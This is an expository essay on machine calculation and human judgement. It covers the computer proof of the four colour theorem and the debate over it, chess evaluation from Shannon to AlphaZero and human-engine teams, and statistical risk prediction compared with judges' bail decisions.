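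The computers ran for about 1,200 hours. Meanwhile Appel, Haken and Haken's daughter Dorothea worked out the final discharging by hand, analysing some 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries with positive charge. People also decided what was worth testing. Heesch could tell at a glance, with at least 80 per cent accuracy, whether a configuration was reducible. He had noticed three features that no known reducible configuration contained, and Appel and Haken avoided configurations with these features, though they had no proof that the features always prevent reduction. If the faster of two computers could not settle a configuration in 30 minutes, they dropped it and looked for a substitute.

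The computer did only routine testing in the finished proof, but it did more while Appel and Haken were developing the proof. Between 1972 and 1975 a program did much of the discharging. They could predict what its early versions would do, but by 1975 it was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies "often much cleverer than those we would have tried". The program helped them work out how to proceed, but they then abandoned it, because each change of approach required a major rewrite, and went back to working by hand.

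Sources disagree about the number of configurations partly because there are several versions. Wilson gives these figures:

| Version | Configurations | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, July 1976 | 1,936 | Included repeats, and configurations that contained others on the list |
| Published proof, December 1977 | 1,482 | Appel and Haken removed the superfluous ones |
| Their later revision | 1,405 | They trimmed the list further |
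| New proof, 1990s | 633 | Other mathematicians built a new set with 32 rules |
| Steinberger's proof, 2008 | 2,832 | Uses only the simplest kind of reducibility |

Another common figure is 1,834, which appears in *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021). It matches none of the versions in Wilson's history.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts this proof has changed the meaning of "proof". Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, sets out his argument in detail. In outline it runs:

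1. A proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and check it within a lifetime.
2. The four colour proof depends on the claim that every configuration in the set is reducible, and nobody has surveyed a proof of that claim.
3. Mathematicians believe the claim because they trust the computer and its program. This trust rests on experience of how well such things work.
4. To learn a fact by running a device that one trusts from experience is to do an experiment.
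5. Mathematicians who accept the theorem have therefore let experiment into mathematics. They know the theorem a posteriori, which means through experience, whereas people had supposed that all theorems are known a priori, by reasoning alone.

Tymoczko compares the computer to Simon, an imaginary and brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon sometimes says that a step is too long to write out but that he has verified it, and the other Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification in their own proofs. Tymoczko thinks an appeal to a computer works the same way, except that people have evidence that computers are reliable. Womack objects that people know how computers work but have no idea how Simon does.

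Secco and Pereira (2017) point out in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that Tymoczko uses "survey" both for taking in a proof as a whole and for checking it step by step. Mathematicians can take in the four colour proof as a whole, since they can follow why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations is enough to prove the theorem, but they cannot check every reduction.

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. Colouring a million maps with four colours would be an experiment, because the next map might still need five. Appel and Haken's computer went through every case, so if it made no mistake, no map needs five. Paulson (2023) makes the same distinction in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, using the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. Extensive calculations supported it, but nobody considered them a proof.

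Womack describes a method that does bring chance into mathematics, Michael Rabin's test for whether a large number is prime. If the number is not prime, testing it with any of at least half of all smaller numbers will show this. A non-prime therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 tests with randomly chosen numbers. Rabin's test leaves some doubt even if the computer works perfectly, whereas the only doubt the computer adds to the four colour proof is whether it worked as intended. The third step of Tymoczko's argument therefore still stands, and most of the replies are about that step.

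### Three replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Mathematicians want to survey proofs to be sure they are correct. They may reasonably worry that a proof too long to survey contains a mistake, but if it contains none, it is a proof in the ordinary sense. A proof does not become a different kind of thing because a beginner cannot follow it. For Teller, computers extend the means of checking, much as pencil, paper and log tables did.

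Teller's argument supports the continuity view of the process. Turing's clerk could carry out every step of a reducibility test, and a machine carries out the same steps. But Teller does not explain how anyone knows the theorem. A correct proof may exist without anyone having a reason to believe it does, and the reason for believing this one exists is still that a computer ran and reported success.

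Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that the proof rests partly on experience but denied that this was new. They took Tymoczko's example of a proof known by reasoning alone, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. With 1 to 50 in one row and 100 down to 51 beneath it, each of the 50 columns adds up to 101, so the total is 5,050. Believing this result means trusting that the method is sound, that the written procedure carries it out, that the person calculating followed the procedure, and that the reported answer is the one they obtained. Believing a computer's calculation means trusting the same four things.

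Detlefsen and Luker show that both kinds of calculation can go wrong in similar ways and that people reasonably trust both. But they don't show that the two are alike, and they overlook a difference in who can check the result. Anyone who doubts 5,050 can redo the sum in a minute. In 1981 Margarita Levin gave the example of the whole population of China doing the calculations for a proof. Nobody could survey the result, even though no computer had been involved. The difficulty of checking comes from the amount of work, whoever does it, as with Richardson's theatre of human computers.

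Relying on experience doesn't necessarily make a result less certain. Secco and Pereira report that the philosopher Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only through experience (a posteriori), but thinks a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

In 1998, Tyler Burge rejected even the claim that our knowledge of the theorem is a posteriori. A mathematician working on a proof uses a lemma she remembers proving yesterday. She does not test her memory first, and "my memory is reliable" is not one of her premises. She is entitled to rely on it until she has a reason for doubt. Burge thinks people can be entitled in the same way to rely on another person's word, and on a computer that does their reasoning for them. They lose this entitlement if the computer turns out to have been faulty.

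Burge's reply is only about trust. People often accept a colleague's word without knowing how the colleague got the result, so being entitled to trust a machine does not show that it works as a person does. His account also fits only part of what mathematicians did. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, remembers someone asking Haken what type of computer he had used. Haken did not know, but said it was blue. Yet one of the journal's referees did not simply trust the computer's result, and tested the configurations with a separate program.

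In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed a computer centre on Long Island, found a single configuration that would prove the four colour theorem if it was reducible in the simplest sense. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations reducible in this sense. Shimamoto asked for a new test anyway, and after 26 hours the computer reported that it was not.

Burge's argument is also stronger for some machines than for others. Appel and Haken knew what procedure their program followed for each configuration. If a trained neural network gave only the result that a configuration was reducible, nobody could say what procedure it had followed, and accepting its answer would be much closer to accepting Simon's.

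### Later proofs and proof checkers

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to go through Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. According to Wilson, they worried most about the discharging done by hand, which nobody had independently checked in full. Before the proof was published, Appel's daughter Laurel had found about 800 mistakes in its 700 pages of detailed working, though most were typing errors and she corrected all but 50 herself. In the early 1980s the German student Ulrich Schmidt found another mistake, which Haken took two weeks to repair.

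Robertson and his colleagues spent a year making their own proof on the same plan. They used a computer for the discharging as well as the reductions, because they considered it more reliable than people for long and complicated checks. This reverses Tymoczko's worry, since the part of the proof that people could survey had become the part mathematicians trusted least. Anyone could repeat the calculation on a home computer in a few hours.

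Georges Gonthier then wrote the proof by Robertson and his colleagues in a formal language, in about 60,000 lines, and a program called Coq verified the whole argument. Wilson dates the verification to September 2004, and Gonthier's account appeared in 2005.

Coq is a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against a fixed list of rules. One rule allows B to follow from A and "if A then B". Coq looks for both statements, compares the symbols, and accepts or rejects B. This takes no insight and does not depend on how the proof was found, so mathematicians can also use checkers on proofs found by AI.

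In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed handling long calculations by running a program once and proving that if it answers yes, the theorem is true. A checker could verify that proof. Gonthier did much the same for reducibility. He proved that his testing program approves only reducible configurations, and Coq checked this proof and ran the program.

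Readers still have to take some things on trust. The checker might contain an error, but there is much less to check in it than in a large collection of special-purpose programs, and other people can inspect it or write their own. The hardware might fail, though many different machines are unlikely to fail in the same way. Readers also have to trust that the checker's rules of logic do not contradict one another.

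People must also make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Gonthier began by defining "map" and "four-colourable". If his definition of a map had accidentally covered only maps with four countries or fewer, Coq would have accepted a correct proof of a trivial theorem. Deciding whether the definitions capture the problem takes a person's judgement, in the ordinary sense of the word, while the rest of the checking is a matter of following rules, as Turing's clerk did.

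Tymoczko could still say that nobody has surveyed the reductions. But mathematicians now rely on the machine for much less, and they have better reasons to trust it than to trust many long proofs written by people.

### Thurston on understanding

The mathematician William Thurston thought this debate had missed the reason for the unease. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he wrote that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. He compared it to the experience of people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want a list.

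Only some of the hostility to the proof was about errors. When Haken presented it in Toronto in 1976, many mathematicians suggested that an error might be hidden in the printouts, and rumours of a serious mistake circulated in the 1980s. But the head of one mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students for a different reason. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would look for a decent proof now that the problem had been solved in the wrong way. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof makes the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

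Thurston's reading also explains why some experts still hope for a short proof, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) reports. If they had wanted only to be sure of the theorem, Gonthier's work in 2005 would have been enough. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) makes the same point with Fermat's Last Theorem. If a machine had produced a valid but incomprehensible proof in 1990, mathematicians could have been sure of the theorem, but they would have lacked the ideas that made the actual proof important.

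Proofs with heavy calculation can still teach mathematicians things they could not learn from Coq's confirmation that the theorem was true. The proof of the 1990s led to a faster way of colouring maps. By Wilson's figures, a computer that does a million operations a second would colour a map of 1,000 countries in one second by the new method and in more than 11 days by Appel and Haken's. In 2026 Carsten Thomassen, Mikkel Thorup and their colleagues went further. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes their work as giving important new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that mathematicians use to represent maps. Viltovsky, in a report for the Russian site Lifehacker, explains that these graphs contain many more reducible configurations than anyone had realised. A computer can therefore start colouring in many places at once, and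 a map with ten times as many countries takes only about ten times as long.

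## Chess engines: how positional judgement became a number

Heinrich Heesch could judge a configuration at a glance, but the proof of the four colour theorem did not depend on his judgement, because a computer could test every configuration to the end. Chess has too many possible games for a computer to do the same. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical game can go about 10^120 ways. A chess program therefore has to stop calculating before the game ends and estimate who stands better, which players call positional judgement.

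### Searching and scoring

A classical chess engine, or chess-playing program, lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function then scores the position at the end of each sequence, with positive scores favouring the engine. The engine works backwards from these scores to choose its move, assuming the opponent will always play the reply that is worst for the engine.

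Suppose the engine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Move | Scores after the two replies | Score the opponent will leave | The same, if −1 is misjudged as +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −1 | −1 | +2 |
| B | +1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The engine picks B, because 0 is better than −1. If the evaluation function gives +2 to the position that deserves −1, the engine picks A and ends up worse off. The search is correct both times, because it only compares numbers, as Turing's clerk could. Turing once did the clerk's work himself. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) recounts that he designed a chess program in 1952 and, having no computer to run it, worked through it on paper.

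An engine uses scores in place of judgement. It can avoid the mistake over move A either by searching past the misjudged position until the problem appears or by scoring that position more accurately.

Shannon's proposed evaluation function needs only simple arithmetic. He gave the king an artificially high value, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. The rest of his formula comes to this:

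f = 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's of queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, weak pawns or available moves. Suppose White has an extra rook, and Black has an extra bishop and an extra pawn. White also has two more weak pawns than Black and eight more available moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 1 + 0.8 = +0.8, which favours White. If each weak pawn subtracts 1 instead of 0.5, the score drops to −0.2, which favours Black.

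Shannon admitted that 0.5 and 0.1 were only his rough estimates, and thought that experiments should settle such values. He thought most maxims of good play, such as putting rooks on open files (columns clear of pawns), were claims about how to evaluate positions and were true only on average. He also warned that the formula fails in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single move. He wrote that a chess program needs "something of the nature of judgement" as well as trial and error.

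### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5, after losing to him 4–2 the year before. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that they thought the search was good enough after the first match and spent most of the time before the second on the evaluation function. The new version recognised about 8,000 features of a position, up from 6,400, and the team had created and tuned most of them by hand. Some of the additions addressed weaknesses that had appeared against Kasparov or in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

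One of Deep Blue's tables of values covered rooks on files. The value depended on whether pawns blocked the file, how well the enemy guarded its far end, how many rooks were on it and how central it was. A pawn that might be able to capture an enemy pawn, and so leave the file, counted as half transparent, and a rook behind it got about half the value it would have had on a clear file. This rule put a number on a judgement that a grandmaster might express as "that file could open soon". Campbell and colleagues say it was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

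The people who chose these numbers sometimes made mistakes. Using an automatic tool, the Deep Blue team found that it had set the values for the pawns that shelter a king systematically too low, and raised them. Deep Blue also drew on human judgement in the opening, where it gave bonuses to moves that grandmasters had favoured in a collection of 700,000 games.

The 1997 result does not show how much the better evaluation contributed, because the team also more than doubled the number of chess chips.

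### An evaluation that nobody wrote

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with none of these values. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes how the program started with the rules and a neural network with random parameters, then played against itself. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a single number, v, that estimates the result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search uses the probabilities to choose which lines to explore and v to compare them.

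As with the learned weather models, training reduces an error. Part of this error is (z − v)², where v is the network's score for a position and z is the result of the game. If the network gave +0.6 to a position in a game that ended in a loss (−1), that part is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. If it gave −0.6, that part is only 0.16. Training also brings the network's move probabilities closer to the choices the search made. For chess, training took about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

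AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

| Engine | Where the scores come from | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's proposal, 1950 | His rough estimates | 1 million, which he called very optimistic |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 8,000 features, mostly set by hand | 126 million on average in the match |
| Stockfish, 2016 champion | Features and weights from strong players and programmers | 60 million |
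| AlphaZero | Training on games against itself | 60,000 |

AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. But *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish came out ahead when it had 30 times as long to think.

A better evaluation can therefore replace an enormous amount of search. In the small example above, it would score the position after move A as −1 without searching further. But less search does not mean less calculation. Putting one position through a large network takes far more arithmetic than adding up a list of features, and the millions of training games also required calculation beforehand. The two programs also ran on different kinds of processor, so the number of positions each one searched is a poor measure of how much computing it did.

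Deep Blue's builders chose how it evaluated positions, so if it overrated a rook, they could find the entry in its table and correct it. AlphaZero learned its evaluation method through training and, like AIFS, has no such entry.

### Teams of people and engines

In June 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400, which are ordinary ratings for club players.

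They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers. They usually narrowed the choice to three moves or fewer, based on their own experience or on agreement among the engines, then split the lines between them and compared different engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position. In one game of the final, nearly every engine's preferred move 23 was a pawn push. They moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance in the centre, and they won.

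Kasparov drew a general lesson, in a passage that Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) reproduces. Weak players with machines and a better process had beaten a strong computer on its own and, more remarkably, strong players with machines and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for this, and the "process" included extensive chess preparation. Stephen had already tried out the opening from that game in hundreds of games with engines. Teams did keep winning for a while. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) counts eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and reports that a team of human and machine consistently took first place. By the sixth, the gap between these teams and machines playing alone was closing. A 32-processor machine without human help came first among 112 participants in the qualifier (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes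 over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but finished sixth in the final, which a human-led team won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

Shoresh and Loewenstein also tested why such teams might work, using programs for both partners. One, Maia, had learned to imitate human players, and the other, Leela, had learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. When they chose different moves, a "manager" program picked one. Counting a draw as half a win, Maia alone scored 40 per cent against a fixed opponent, and a weak version of Leela scored 35 per cent. With a strong chess engine as manager, the pair scored at most 50 per cent. With a manager that had learned only from game results and was not given the proposed moves, the pair scored 54 per cent. So knowing which partner to trust in which kind of position is a different skill from playing well, and the amateurs of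 2005 may have had it.

This advantage disappeared when Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela much stronger than Maia. Neither manager could then do better than Leela alone. A third manager, which could simulate the opponent's replies and so would not be allowed in a real game, still gained from Maia's advice. Maia therefore still suggested some good moves, but the first two managers could not identify them.

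In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that even if an engine helps a person play much better, this does not show that the pair plays better than the engine would alone.

### Correspondence chess since the neural engines

In international correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game, a published analysis and the engines of the time favoured castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the defender could draw it by setting up a blockade. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The engines could not search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames.

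By the time Edwards won his championship, neural-network engines had closed most such gaps. He took the title with two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. In another game in that final, he worked out a slow plan to force a pawn forward, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. He thinks such long manoeuvres may be the main hope people have left. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he also warned players against letting personal preference lead them to slightly inferior openings.

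The next final, which ended in August 2025, had 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of a player, and ten people shared the title (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2025). A year later, 54 per cent of the games in the following final had finished, all of them draws (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026).

These results show that hardly anyone can now add enough to beat another player who has an engine. People may still add something, since experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, so a small improvement may not change the result, and the finals do not match the players against an engine playing alone. The players also still decide, in the sense that each of them submits every move and could overrule the engine at any time. Like the hurricane forecasters with DeepMind's tracks, they need a good reason to overrule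 it and rarely have one.

### Was the judgement calculation all along?

Shannon expected a good chess machine to force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Anyone who takes the first option can point to AlphaZero, which arrived at common human openings by itself. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, quoted in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), says it is especially strong in precisely the positions that call for "feeling", "insight" or "intuition", where older engines tend to drift. If arithmetic can handle these positions, perhaps a grandmaster's intuition has always been arithmetic too, done without the grandmaster being aware of it.

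Two processes can reach the same move by different routes, so an engine that matches a master's move has not necessarily reached it as the master did. In an experiment Shannon cites, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, and one considered 44 positions before choosing a move. AlphaZero examines that many in less than a thousandth of a second. Chase and Simon later found, as Ciancarini and Pareschi summarise, that experts quickly recognise meaningful arrangements of pieces, which guides what they examine next. AlphaZero loosely resembles this, more than Deep Blue did, because its network also narrows the search. When classifying studies of chess programs, Ciancarini and Pareschi did not accept strong moves alone as evidence that a program plans.

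The evidence therefore favours the view that engines reach the same results by a different route. Still, the calculation reading is partly right about what players were judging. Under the rules of chess only the result matters, so a master who says that White's active pieces matter more than Black's extra pawn is predicting who will do better rather than deciding what matters, and the prediction can be wrong. AlphaZero's v is a prediction of the same thing, and engines took over positional judgement so completely because most of it was prediction.

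### What makes chess easy for machines

Chess has a fixed aim and a short list of legal moves, both players can see the whole board, and nobody disputes a checkmate. AlphaZero's training depended on all of this. A computer could play millions of games at no risk to anyone and score each one at the end. In fields where people disagree about the result or never learn it, the training error (z − v)² can't be calculated, because there is no agreed result z to compare with the prediction v.

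Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to follow correspondence players within a decade. His warning is plausible for the parts of their work that resemble a chess score, such as estimating whether a tumour will grow. It is weaker for deciding whether a frail patient should accept a hard operation for a few more months of life, because no final score measures what those months are worth. AI systems have also begun to choose scientific experiments, a task that falls between these two.

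Even in chess, people can reconsider the aim of the game. About 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn, and *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a trial of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar to address this. A draw in which one side has more material would count 3–1 instead of 2–2. Programmers could adapt an engine to the new scores. One reader objected that players would stop making sacrifices and that the game would be poorer for it, and games between engines cannot settle whether he is right.

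## Bail and sentencing: statistical prediction compared with judges

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble, and decide how much risk is acceptable. If the defendant is released, the prediction can be checked against what happens, but the outcome can't be used to determine how much risk was acceptable. Psychologists were comparing people's predictions of this kind with those made by formulas before computers could do the arithmetic.

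### Formulas and clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, somebody puts the facts into a fixed formula or table. Meehl found about 20 studies that tried both. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the statistical method did as well or better in all of them, after they corrected the scoring of one study that Meehl had counted as a win for the clinicians.

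Possibly the oldest comparison concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted, for each of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois, how many of 21 factors were favourable, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences. He gave every factor the same weight, so the score could be calculated by hand. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than Burgess's method at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

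William Grove later pooled 136 studies, containing 617 comparisons, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. He counted one method as better in a study if its lead in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formula's average advantage at about 10 per cent. The experts' training and experience made almost no difference to the results. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more.

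The statistical methods' advantage of 10 per cent is modest. Experts did about as well in nearly half the studies, but they rarely did better.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to statistical prediction. Suppose a formula gives a professor a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on Friday, and the researcher then learns that he has broken his thigh bone and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to 0.84. No formula covers every fact like this, but people notice them. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they may affect a good number of cases.

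Grove and Meehl reply with simple arithmetic. If an expert and a formula each make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80, they are equally accurate on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. An expert who is right on 12 of those 20 gets four more right overall than the formula. But experts rarely beat formulas in the studies, so Grove and Meehl conclude that the experts' "broken legs" tend to be mistakes.

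When experts disagreed with the formula, they must have been wrong more often than right in the studies it won, and right about as often as wrong in the ties. Grove and Meehl concede that most disagreements may arise because experts weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently, rather than because they know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. If a few sound overrides are hidden among many careless ones, a ban on overriding would prevent the sound ones too. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study on this point.

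Other critics objected that figures for a group do not apply to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a delinquent does not have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending just because 80 per cent of delinquents from similar homes do. In his view, the delinquent either will or won't reoffend, and someone who knew all the causes could tell which. But nobody at a bail hearing knows all the causes. Grove and Meehl imagine a doctor who makes a similar objection when a patient asks how many people die in a certain operation. The patient should not be satisfied to hear that the figures are irrelevant because every patient is unique.

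### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares a program's predictions with judges' bail decisions, using records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained the program to predict misconduct before trial from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The program combined many decision trees (branching lists of questions), each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

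Testing such a program is harder than testing a weather model, because if a judge jails someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, since the judge may have acted on something the record omits, such as a gang tattoo.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because New York's courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. In a hypothetical case where two judges each see 100 defendants, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average.

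| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge's 90, minus the 10 whom the program ranks as riskiest | 80 | 12 |

The strict judge and the program each left 80 people free, and the researchers know how all of them behaved. There were 12 failures among those the program released and 14 among those the judge released. This method cannot show how people whom even the most lenient judges jail would behave if the program released them, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about them.

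In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the program reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges had. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds, but there were reductions in every category, including violent crime.

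In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) highlight the New York study's findings about judges. The judges released defendants with a 75 per cent risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from all levels of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

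### When judges overrule a score

A program that does better in a simulation might not help in a courtroom, where the judge can ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override a program's recommendations. A judge who jails more people than the program recommends may only be stricter, so they compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. If both release 80 people out of 100, and more of the judge's 80 get into trouble, the judge has made worse predictions.

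By this test, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent did better than the program. So some bail cases do have "broken legs", facts that justify overriding the program, but most judges cannot pick them out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample had only 62 judges, so the 10 per cent is about six people, and the explanation of their success is tentative.

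The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court produced less favourable results. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on nine factors, mostly from the defendant's criminal history. A further formula turned the points into a recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature.

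Judges who had not seen the recommendation departed from it in 30 per cent of cases, and judges who had seen it departed from it in about 25 per cent. Seeing it did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. Always following the recommendation would have made their decisions worse, mainly because it was for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while judges on their own required cash bail in 25 per cent. A large language model's decisions would also have been worse than the judges' own.

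The New York and Wisconsin results are compatible. The New York program learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the Wisconsin score adds up a few points. The Wisconsin recommendation also depends on how much risk the county will tolerate, which is not a prediction. The main error rate in the trial counts a needless demand for cash and a missed offence equally. Someone who thinks missed offences are much worse could prefer the harsher recommendations, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also provide a way to weight the two errors differently.

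Judges in these courts often overrule the scores, so human review is more than nominal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on scores too heavily, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. But if most overrides make the predictions worse, accuracy is a poor reason to let judges make the final decision, and a better reason would have to come from the parts of that decision other than prediction.

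Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong.

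### Separating the prediction from the stakes

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decisions into prediction and judgement. They treat AI as a technology that improves prediction, and they use "judgement" narrowly to mean working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. A machine can estimate the chance of rain, but a person still has to decide whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella all day.

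For bail, let p be the probability that a released defendant commits an offence, C the harm the offence would do, and D the harm of detaining the defendant. The judge should detain if

p × C > D

Suppose the machine estimates p at 0.3, and two judges agree that D is 2. The first judge sets C at 10, so the expected harm of release, pC, is 3. That is more than D, so this judge detains the defendant. The second sets C at 5, which makes the expected harm 1.5, and releases the defendant. Neither has made a mistake about the defendant. Each judge detains when the risk is above D/C, which is 20 per cent for the first and 40 per cent for the second, so they disagree only about defendants between those two levels.

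A better prediction could end their disagreement without changing either judge's values. Suppose a new program can divide the defendants with a 30 per cent risk into two equal groups, one with a 10 per cent risk and the other with a 50 per cent risk. Both judges would now release the first group and detain the second. Some disagreements in court that look like clashes of values may therefore come from poor information.

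The model explains a good deal about bail, but prediction and judgement are not as separate as the model makes them. Someone has to decide which outcome p refers to, and choosing between a missed court date and a violent crime is already a judgement about what matters. Programs usually predict new arrests or convictions because the courts have records of those, but many crimes go unreported, and arrests depend on where the police look.

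The makers of a risk score must also choose between kinds of fairness. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants from the north of a city would reoffend, and 20 of 100 from the south. In both areas, a score labels 60 per cent of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60 per cent of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. It therefore labels 50 people in the north, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in the south, 8 of them wrongly. Only 50 people in the north would not have reoffended, so 40 per cent of them are wrongly labelled. In the south there are 80 such people, and 10 per cent are wrongly labelled. When groups reoffend at different rates, a score that makes mistakes cannot be equal on all three measures, and more data will not settle which kind of equality its makers should choose.

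The model also fits bail better than sentencing. A bail judge mainly considers what the defendant might do, while a sentencing judge also considers what the offender deserves for the crime, and that does not depend on p.

### Learning the weights from past decisions

A program could also try to learn C and D from the files, without asking the judge. If the judge releases everyone with a risk below 20 per cent and detains everyone above it, the judge must be treating an offence as five times as bad as a detention. The program can learn only this ratio, since multiplying both C and D by ten would not change any decision.

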